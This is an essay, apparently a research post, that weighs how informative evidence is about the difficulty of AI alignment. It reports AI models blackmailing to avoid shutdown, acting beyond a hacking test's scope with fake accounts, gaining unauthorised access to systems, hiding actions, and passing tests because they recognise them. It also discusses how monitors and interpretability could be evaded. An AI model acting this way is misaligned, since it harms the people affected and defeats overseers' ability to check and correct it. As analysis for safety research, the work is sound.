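Knowing how hard alignment is would be valuable for choosing between actions that help at one level of difficulty and do harm at another. It isn't needed to choose an action that is good at every level.

| Action | Easy world | Intermediate world | Very hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting | Exposes reckless or harmful use | Exposes skipped safety work | Provides evidence for a halt |
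| Better tests of whether a system is safe | Show that people can rely on it | Help keep the risk low | Help prove the danger to others |
| Refining current training methods | Largely finishes the job | Helps, but is not enough | May hide the problem |
| A national race to build advanced AI first | May keep it from hostile groups | Gambles on solving alignment in a hurry | Brings disaster closer |
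| A long global halt | Gives up years of benefits | Buys time if it holds | May be the only protection |

The first two actions are robust, meaning useful whichever world turns out to be real. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens (2025) supports reporting rules and whistleblower protection even though he expects modest regulation to fail to prevent extinction. These measures make dangerous behaviour more visible, which could raise concern later. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) reason similarly about international governance. They compare three ways to govern AI: an international monopoly, a system for verifying what countries do, and rules against the spread of dangerous AI. In their view nobody can yet say which of these is the most practical, but a range of policies would pay off well under any of them.

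People can even support the same work for opposite reasons. The profile *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, on the website of the research training programme MATS, lists new interests that include ways to verify what data centres are computing. Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is solved for current models and wants to prevent human conflict. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible would want the same technology to check that countries were obeying a moratorium.

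The value of perfect information in the worked example would stay at 7.8 points if a reporting law added three percentage points to the chance of a good outcome in every world, whatever else the funder did. Some robust actions raise that value by making it easier to act on what people learn. Dickens favours monitoring large amounts of computing power partly because it would make shutting down AI systems more feasible later. If such monitoring raised the payoff of pause advocacy in the very hard world from 0.40 to 0.50, the value of perfect information would rise to 8.3 points.

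Martin explains how refining current training methods could do harm. A method too weak to align transformative AI can still make today's models more useful and better behaved. At best, work on it takes resources from something better, and at worst it speeds up AI while concealing misalignment. This is why pessimists often accuse optimists of doing capabilities research under another name. Martin thinks the accusation is somewhat weaker because nobody knows which methods will be enough. Olah responds to this uncertainty by supporting any method that goes beyond what people would have worked on anyway and that reduces risk in some scenarios.

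Building frontier models to study them involves higher stakes. Anthropic argues that researchers need access to near-human systems because many of the most serious problems may appear only there. Building such models could be essential if alignment is moderately hard, but if it is very hard, building them brings systems that nobody can control closer. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off, and learning how hard alignment is would do a lot to resolve it.

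### Acting as if alignment is tractable

Some people argue that the probabilities matter less than they seem to, because everyone should concentrate on the worlds where effort makes the most difference. In an easy world, market pressure and ordinary caution will prevent misalignment anyway. In a very hard world, only stopping AI development would help, and that is extremely difficult to achieve. The worlds in between are the most "affectable", so people should act as if they live in one, even if its probability is well below 50%. The argument uses this formula:

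expected value of an intervention = P(world) × value of the intervention in that world × tractability of the intervention

Tractability is roughly how feasible the intervention is. In the example above, the very hard world has a probability of 0.2, and a successful halt improves the outcome there by 60 points. If advocacy succeeds half the time, the formula gives 0.2 × 60 × 0.5 = 6 points. If it succeeds one time in 20, the formula gives only 0.6. The value of perfect information then falls from 7.8 to 2.4 points, because a funder who learned that alignment was very hard could do little about it.

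If nothing the funder does affects the outcome in the easy or very hard world, learning how hard alignment is has no value to the funder. Technical research is best in the intermediate world and no worse than anything else in the other two, so the funder should choose it whatever the probabilities are.

But the formula counts an intervention's effect in only one world, and the same intervention may do harm in another. Suppose building a stronger model for safety research improves the outcome by 10 points in the intermediate world, which has a probability of 0.5, and worsens it by 30 points in the very hard world, which has a probability of 0.2. The formula gives the project 5 points for the intermediate world. Including the very hard world subtracts 6, so the project does harm on average. If the probability of the very hard world fell to 0.1, the project would be worth doing. In a case like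 this, it is dangerous to act as if alignment is tractable without finding out whether it is.

Policies designed for a world where alignment is very hard could be counterproductive in one where it is tractable. If so, the best actions in the two worlds conflict, which makes it useful to know which one we are in. Tractable worlds also vary widely in difficulty, and people who agree to focus on them still have to choose between light and heavy regulation, or between oversight and interpretability.

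Anthropic takes a portfolio approach, which reflects the sensible part of the argument. The company aims much of its research at intermediate scenarios, while also trying to develop ways to recognise a pessimistic scenario and warn others.

### Danger in an easy world

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Dickens gives a different reason to think that knowing the difficulty of alignment may not change much. Dickens argues that people could easily fail even if alignment is no harder than the steam engine. Early engineers learned from mistakes. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 but never overcame its problems. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769 had no brakes and allegedly hit a wall. Such mistakes broke machines or at worst killed a driver, but a comparable mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone.

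Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, and describes two ways this might happen. In one, developers align a system slightly below the dangerous level and then scale it up. Their methods fail on the new system, and it escapes before they can do the little experimenting needed to fix them. In the other, a developer knows how to align superintelligence but skips the work because they fear a competitor or want power.

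A reader objected that if methods tested on weaker systems do not carry over, as in the first story, alignment is a harder problem than the steam engine. The objection seems right about the meaning of "easy", and such a world would rank as harder on Martin's scale. It doesn't affect the second story, where the technical problem is easy and failure comes from competition and character. Hubinger also says that developers could fail in a steam-engine world, but he expects them to succeed. He disagrees with Dickens partly about how responsibly companies and governments will behave, and learning how hard the technical problem is would not settle that.

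If Dickens is right, misalignment would still be a concern in an easy world, because developers would need rules that make them use the methods they have, and perhaps a pause to give them time. Suppose the chances of a good outcome in the easy world are 0.70 with technical research, 0.76 with governance of misuse and 0.85 with pause advocacy, and the other worlds stay as before. Pause advocacy then becomes the best choice for someone with no evidence about the difficulty. The value of perfect information falls from 7.8 to 5 points, and those 5 points all come from switching to research in the intermediate world. The value would fall to zero only if pause advocacy were best there too.

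Learning that alignment is moderately easy might not change where Dickens donates. He puts the chance of doom at around 50%, far lower than the strongest pessimists do, but he still directs donations towards a global ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe. He calls this a bad plan that is less bad than the others, and admits he has no strong argument for that ranking. He also thinks that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research, and that a pause is the best way to handle problems other than misalignment.

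### Who could change course

Abandoning technical research also wastes some training and unfinished work. Suppose this loss is worth 6 percentage points to the funder in the main example. The switch to governance in the easy world then gains nothing, and the switch to pause advocacy in the very hard world gains 24 points instead of 30. The value of perfect information falls from 7.8 to 4.8 points, and the value of the imperfect alarm falls from 2.95 to 1.75.

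Individual researchers can move easily between related subjects. Garriga-Alonso is now interested in verifying data-centre workloads, which still requires technical skills. Leike reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code, which probably makes it easier to take up a new technical topic. Moving from interpretability to diplomacy is much harder, because a researcher may have to start again in a field where years of technical experience are of little use.

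A funder with uncommitted money can change direction faster, but may still face restrictions on how to spend it. Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an American charitable account that cannot give to political groups. If a donor in this position learned that alignment was very hard, they might be unable to spend most of the money on the lobbying that a halt seemed to require.

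How hard it is for a laboratory to change course depends on what it learns. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected its approach and resource allocation to "rapidly adjust" as it learned more about which scenario it was in. If alignment proves easy, it can move staff from safety research to policy and keep selling its models. If alignment proves very hard, it has to argue against its own main activity and give up its position to any competitor that carries on. Critics of the 2023 plan pointed out that it involved building more powerful models in every scenario, since even a warning that alignment was very hard would require evidence from those models.

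How hard it is to change strategy varies most for governments. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* argues that a government pursuing cooperative development can move towards a moratorium by gradually tightening controls on frontier models. It could also move back from a moratorium to cooperation, though AI might advance very suddenly if chips had kept improving in the meantime. A government racing for strategic advantage would find it far harder to switch, because the race destroys the trust that an agreement needs. The paper therefore suggests defaulting to cooperative development when the difficulty of alignment is uncertain, if circumstances allow. A government that starts a race because it expects alignment to be easy may be unable to stop when it learns otherwise.

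## What evidence could tell an easy world from a hard one

People who can still change course need evidence that distinguishes an easy world from a hard one. The strength of that evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which was 6 for the alarm in the earlier example.

Suppose a model would pass a safety test with probability 0.95 if alignment is easy and 0.80 if it is very hard, and an observer starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely. If the model passes, the observer's probability that alignment is easy rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If it fails, the probability that alignment is very hard rises to 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 80%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2 in favour of the easy world for a pass and 4 in favour of the very hard world for a failure.

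At that rate it takes about eight independent passes to cancel out one failure. But this person should expect a pass 87.5% of the time, so the test will usually change very little. In the earlier three-world example, if the model would pass with probability 0.90 in the intermediate world, the test is worth about 0.6 percentage points to the funder, compared with 2.95 for the imperfect alarm.

The probabilities someone would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the probability they started with (here 0.875 × 0.543 + 0.125 × 0.20 = 0.50). So anyone who would treat a failure as evidence that alignment is very hard has to treat a pass as at least slight evidence that it isn't. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that experiments on deliberately misaligned models are critical for producing evidence that the hard problems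 are real. A reader pointed out in a comment that good experiments should also be able to show that those problems aren't real.

### Why a long run of passes can mean little

If a model passed ten independent safety tests, the probability of an easy world would rise from 50% to about 85%. But safety tests are unlikely to be independent, because a model may pass all of them for the same reason.

Suppose that in three-quarters of very hard worlds, the model behaves well whenever people might be checking, and so passes every test. In the rest, it passes each test only 20% of the time. The chance of passing a single test is still 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80, but the chance of passing ten in a row is now about 0.75. In the easy world, where the model doesn't hide bad behavior but fails one test in 20, that chance is about 0.60. Ten straight passes would therefore lower the probability of the easy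 world from 50% to about 44%.

This result depends on the invented numbers and on the assumption that slips in the easy world are independent. But it shows that adding more tests of the same kind may not help at all. Models have become better at recognising when people are testing them, so it is more plausible than it was a few years ago that they pass different tests for the same reason.

### Very hard worlds that look easy

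The main obstacle is that, as Anthropic warned in 2023, a very hard world might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist. If today's models would behave equally well in both worlds, their good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of which world we are in.

In Anthropic's chess analogy, a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can't easily spot a grandmaster's. People are still the stronger player in many cases where they check a model's work. Some problems might appear only when systems understand their own situation well, can deceive people successfully or develop strategies that people don't understand. Anthropic also expects that signs of a very hard world could be sudden and hard to notice.

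An optimist could object, with some justification, that a pessimistic theory is impossible to refute if it predicts good behaviour now and disaster later. Good behaviour from today's models doesn't count against such a theory, but obvious misbehaviour doesn't support it either, unless the theory made that misbehaviour more probable than the optimistic theory did. A pessimist who cited models blackmailing people in tests as evidence that alignment is hard should count better training that stops the blackmail as evidence against that view. A pessimist who always expected today's models to look fine can ignore both results, but then needs some other reason to think alignment is very hard.

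### Is difficulty easier to detect than to solve?

One argument for finding out first is that people may be able to discover that alignment is hard without being close to solving it. The usual reasons for expecting it to be hard are that models might generalise badly outside their training, change abruptly as they improve, or learn to deceive. These problems could all appear before superintelligence, and researchers might be able to observe them in small, weak systems.

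The proposed method turns intuitions about difficulty, many based on an analogy with human evolution, into predictions about systems less capable than people. The most useful predictions would be ones that optimists and pessimists disagree on. If alignment is extremely hard, the reason might even be easier to prove mathematically or demonstrate in an experiment. Supporters concede that earlier attempts to find such predictions had little success.

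Looking for causes is different from checking whether a particular alignment method works. A method that relies on human feedback strongly rewards good behaviour as long as people can judge it, so it might fail only when systems approach or pass human ability. People might then discover the failure too late.

Another common way to gauge difficulty is to solve the easy parts of alignment, move on to harder parts, and estimate from the rate of progress how much remains. But solving easy problems may reveal little about the hard ones. Progress is a good guide only if the solutions really work and no single unsolved problem blocks the rest. For example, enough human supervision can get a chatbot to say nice things, but this may have little to do with whether its good behaviour survives a sudden gain in capability. This objection seems right, and people who favour learning the difficulty first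 accept it. It is a reason to look at causes directly instead of extrapolating from progress.

Some experiments on weak systems provide little evidence about how hard alignment is. If researchers deliberately train a small model to deceive them, they will probably succeed whether alignment is easy or very hard, so success has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Misalignment that appears without anyone trying to produce it is more informative. Hubinger reports such a case, in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks then became misaligned in much more serious ways. Researchers have since found partial remedies.

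### Whether good behaviour carries over

Easy and hard worlds should differ in how well alignment training works in situations it didn't cover. Several experiments published in 2026 bear on this.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers found that models from across the industry sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) and tried several remedies, mostly on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included it.

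The team considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training in other skills might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was the main cause. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the dilemmas gave the model control of tools such as email. Without relevant training, the model seemed to treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as AIs do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

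The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test. About 10,000 examples of the model behaving well reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these, containing 85 million tokens (short pieces of text), reduced it to about 1%.

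Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on data much less like the test: conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as the 85 million. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour went back up to 19%. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

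These results point towards an easier world, because an ordinary gap in training caused a frightening failure and a modest amount of unrelated material largely removed that failure. But they come from situations that people can still check, so someone who thinks alignment is very hard because people will lose the ability to check might have predicted much the same. The training may also have partly taught models to recognise the scenarios as tests, in which case the improvement would mean less.

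The same study shows that a good test score can be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the broader methods. Once developers have trained a model on a test, it will probably pass whether alignment is easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls close to 1.

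AI systems can now find remedies of this kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a model for about half an hour, then repeated this to improve its scores. The best methods greatly reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test that the automated researchers had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced people worked on the same problems for up to eight hours each and produced less effective methods.

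This is good news about problems that people can already measure, which is why Chen and colleagues chose them. They contrast these problems with supervising work that people can't judge. If alignment turns out to be very hard, the second kind of problem will probably be the cause, so the result does more to distinguish an "easy" world from a "medium-easy" one than to rule out a very hard one.

Other findings are less encouraging. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained different models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them all identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Developers can use this to steer a model, and Li and colleagues used it to reduce misbehaviour. But it also means that a model's behaviour in alignment training is not enough to predict how it will behave elsewhere.

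Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey (2026) made a broader judgement in *Interpretability team priorities update*: alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from experience, not from an experiment with a measured rate. It is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious training did not carry over. Some methods work widely and many don't, and researchers often learn which is which only by trying them. You would expect more of them to work in an easy world, but it would be surprising in a very hard world that training on simple advice about other people's dilemmas worked so well. The findings together fit an intermediate world best, at least for models that people can still supervise.

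### Failures with real consequences

Some of the evidence comes from misbehaviour that developers did not stage. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, had gone beyond its instructions during a test of its hacking skills. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and had switched off Anthropic's safeguards for released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

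This is hard to reconcile with a world in which ordinary training reliably produces common-sense good behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether alignment is very hard, because people could see what the model had done and try to correct it.

Newer models behaved better when tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute, which had both studied the same incident, disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. The improvement is evidence for an easier world if it came from training, but if it came from awareness of the tests, it is about as probable in a very hard world as in an easy one.

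Staged tests also continue to find problems. In a 2026 update to the blackmail research, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four more kinds of failure in simulated high-stakes work: leading models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that such failures still occur, but not how common they are.

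Finding no misbehaviour is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. During security tests run by an outside partner, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as severe. The second search is much stronger evidence than the first,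 although it would still miss misbehaviour that leaves no signs of internet access.

### What would show that the easy period is over

Hubinger thinks developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems that could make alignment hard, and his essay describes what would have to change for them to meet the hard ones. He worries about training that brings out misaligned "personas", his term for the characters a model can take on.

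| Possible source of difficulty | The situation in November 2025 | What would show that the hard version has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a model's work | People could check it directly, and used AI help mainly to save time | Work so complex that people cannot tell whether it is good, even with effort |
| Misaligned personas | Models wrote down their bad intentions, misbehaved openly and gave themselves away in staged scenarios | Models that hide their misalignment well |
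| Training on long-term goals | Developers did little of it | A lot of training on tasks such as running a company, producing agents that pursue their own goals over long periods |

Hubinger considers the last of these the most dangerous. Long-term tasks reward gaining resources and influence. An agent with lasting goals also has a reason to pretend to be aligned during training, because training would otherwise change those goals. Its results then look good, so training doesn't correct it. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He gave 10–15% to misaligned personas and 5–10% to misalignment from learning to predict text, before any further training.

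By November 2025 he had cut the last figure to 1–5%, because much larger models trained in this way still behaved like predictors rather than agents. This is a rare published example of someone revising a specific estimate about alignment in response to evidence. The midpoints of his ranges imply that he considered the evidence about 2.6 times more likely if this kind of training is harmless than if it is not. But he had never expected most of the danger to come from this kind of training, so the revision changed his overall view little.

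There are some signs of movement on the other two routes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also mentions AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These developments make it less likely that people would notice if a model were hiding bad goals, though they don't show that one is.

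Hubinger thought that developers were also clearly moving towards training on long-term goals. His example is Vending-Bench, a test of how well a model can run a business over a long period. If developers trained models on tasks like it, they would be rewarding them for acquiring resources, protecting themselves and seeking power, which would be the first step in his argument. The existence of such a test is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because developers would want models that can run a business whether alignment is easy or hard.

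The second row of the table is awkward because a model that hides its misalignment well cannot be distinguished from an aligned one by its behaviour. Hubinger hopes that interpretability will supply the other kind of evidence needed, since a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without getting better at not thinking about the test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this hope in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method also helped auditors investigate a model that researchers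 had deliberately misaligned.

One reader of Hubinger's essay doubted that this advantage would last. Early evidence suggests that models can increasingly control their own internal activity, and developers who train against what interpretability reveals might teach models to conceal it. Using interpretability only to check models, and never to train them, would reduce that risk.

Garriga-Alonso, the optimist who left AI safety work, challenged Hubinger from the other side in a comment on the essay. He argued that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls, because each new model is only somewhat better than the last and no single one will suddenly be able to take over. He also thinks several predictions of the older pessimistic theories have already proved false, such as that AI would pass through the range of human intelligence in minutes.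 Hubinger agreed that the present level of investment is working, but still expects the problem to get much harder.

Much of this disagreement is about whether tests of one model are good evidence about the next. Hubinger replied that AI capability grows smoothly but exponentially, so the gap between successive models keeps widening. Another commenter objected that this depends on the units, since the gap may be roughly constant if you measure it by how often people prefer the new model's answers to the old one's. Neither measure shows whether alignment methods that worked on one model keep working on its successor, but developers could record that directly with each release.

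### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

A developer's overall case for the safety of its models should combine all these kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such a case for the models the company had in July 2026. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without anyone having noticed.

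Anthropic gives four reasons for that last claim: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training these models received, and its tests of their alignment. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason, and a model that was good at hiding its misalignment could undermine more than one of them. Anthropic acknowledges that models may be more aware of tests than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

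METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but their reasons differed from Anthropic's. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

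The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

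METR's agreement that the risk was low is almost no evidence that alignment is easy, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one however hard alignment is. The reassurance also weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

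The reviewers' doubt about detection matters even more for judging how hard alignment is. A finding of low risk is good evidence only if the same methods would probably have given a different result if the risk were high. Cotra (2026), who works with METR, describes a similar problem across the industry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and when a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to do well on that test. Cotra adds that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. Such claims can't help tell an easy world from a hard one either.

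The signals at the end of 2026 are thus reasonably good at revealing open misbehaviour and at showing whether a remedy works beyond the cases used in training, but poor at distinguishing an aligned model from one that is good at appearing aligned. More tests of the existing kind would help little with this, but tests that are harder for a misaligned model to pass could help a lot. Suppose that checks of a model's internal activity, or scenarios kept out of training, cut its chance of passing in a very hard world from 0.80 to 0.40 and left its chances in the other worlds unchanged. A pass would then move even odds to about 70 to 30 in favour of the easy world, and a failure would move them to about 92 to 8 against it. For the funder in the three-world example, the value of the test would rise from 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and the whole increase would come from catching misaligned models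 that the weaker test would have let through.

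## How informative forecasters expect near-term signals to be

The likelihood ratios in the examples so far were invented. A few researchers have tried to measure how informative real events would be, either by asking forecasters how much an event would change their estimates or by tracking how much events changed the odds in a betting market. Their studies cover catastrophe from AI, or world events in general, rather than alignment difficulty alone. An estimate of catastrophe also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, how careful its developers are and whether a misaligned system could kill everyone. Strong evidence that alignment is hard might therefore barely change the estimate of someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely for other reasons.

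### Two camps look for a shared test

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

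The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports each side's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an essentially permanent collapse. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to talk about regulation. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an account of the study in 2025.

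Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. It also isn't unusual for opponents to keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent in this way reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

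The more useful result is the list of cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives some of the median answers. Each median was taken separately, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's forecasts would be.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
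|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
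| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment. The sceptics cared more about lethal technology and AI visibly seeking power, because they distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. The contrast is clearest in the second row, where a theoretical solution to alignment would remove nearly all of the median concerned participant's worry and none of the median sceptic's. So good news about alignment difficulty would mainly change the views of people who already think that difficulty is what makes AI dangerous.

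Each side's best crux was whether people it trusts would change their minds. This makes sense for a forecaster, since respected colleagues presumably change their minds for a reason, but it is little help to anyone planning research. Funders can only pay for work that might give someone like Paul Christiano reason to worry less.

Some popular topics had no informational value for the median participant on either side. These included faster economic growth, a law requiring tests before release, and at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models adopting goals such as acquiring resources as a means to other ends. One participant explained that such a demonstration would not be very difficult to produce. The result is therefore likely whichever side is right, which is also the weakness of experiments that deliberately train a model to deceive.

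### How the scores work

Rosenberg and colleagues score a question by the expected fall in entropy, which can differ from its value for a decision. To show how large the best scores are, they use the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. The participant's estimate falls to 6.2% if the crux comes true and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The expected estimate is still 25%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

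A 25% forecast has an entropy of 0.811 bits. A yes on the crux, which has a 20% chance, would leave 0.335 bits, and a no would leave 0.878, slightly more than before. The expected remaining entropy is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits, so the crux removes about 0.042 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811, so the crux scores about 5% of the maximum. For at least half of the concerned group, the best crux on the list scored about 5% of that person's maximum, and for at least half of the sceptics it scored about 10%.

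The percentages make the sceptics' cruxes look more informative than they are. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has only 0.081 bits of uncertainty, and a crux that removes a tenth of that removes less than a fifth as many bits as the concerned participant's crux. The median sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.1%, could not consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%.

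A separate measure, the value of discrimination, is how much less two people should expect to disagree once they know the answer to a crux. Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that the chance would be 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% otherwise, but Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. They are 39 points apart today and will be less than one point apart in 2030, whether or not the growth happens. The question of whether it will happen would therefore score almost the maximum. A crux can score below zero if the answer would probably push two people further apart.

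No question in the study was nearly as informative as Alice and Bob's. The best shared crux was about evaluators, chiefly the organisation now called METR. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%. Sceptics would become more worried after a positive finding, and concerned participants less worried after years without one.

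Much of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. An event in the 2020s can't settle a disagreement about the 2100s, though it can show which group's predicted developments are happening later than expected.

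### Better questions from interviews

The institute's next study, *Conditional Trees*, tested whether a better method could find more informative questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person which events would noticeably change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions. A team then turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

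Eight superforecasters who had taken part in the 2023 debate spent about a minute on each question, then around 20 minutes on each of the best ones. Most of them also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

| Question | Source | Average share of the maximum |
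|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| OpenAI's "superalignment" project succeeds | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| A question about AI-made films | Forecasting sites | 0.00% |

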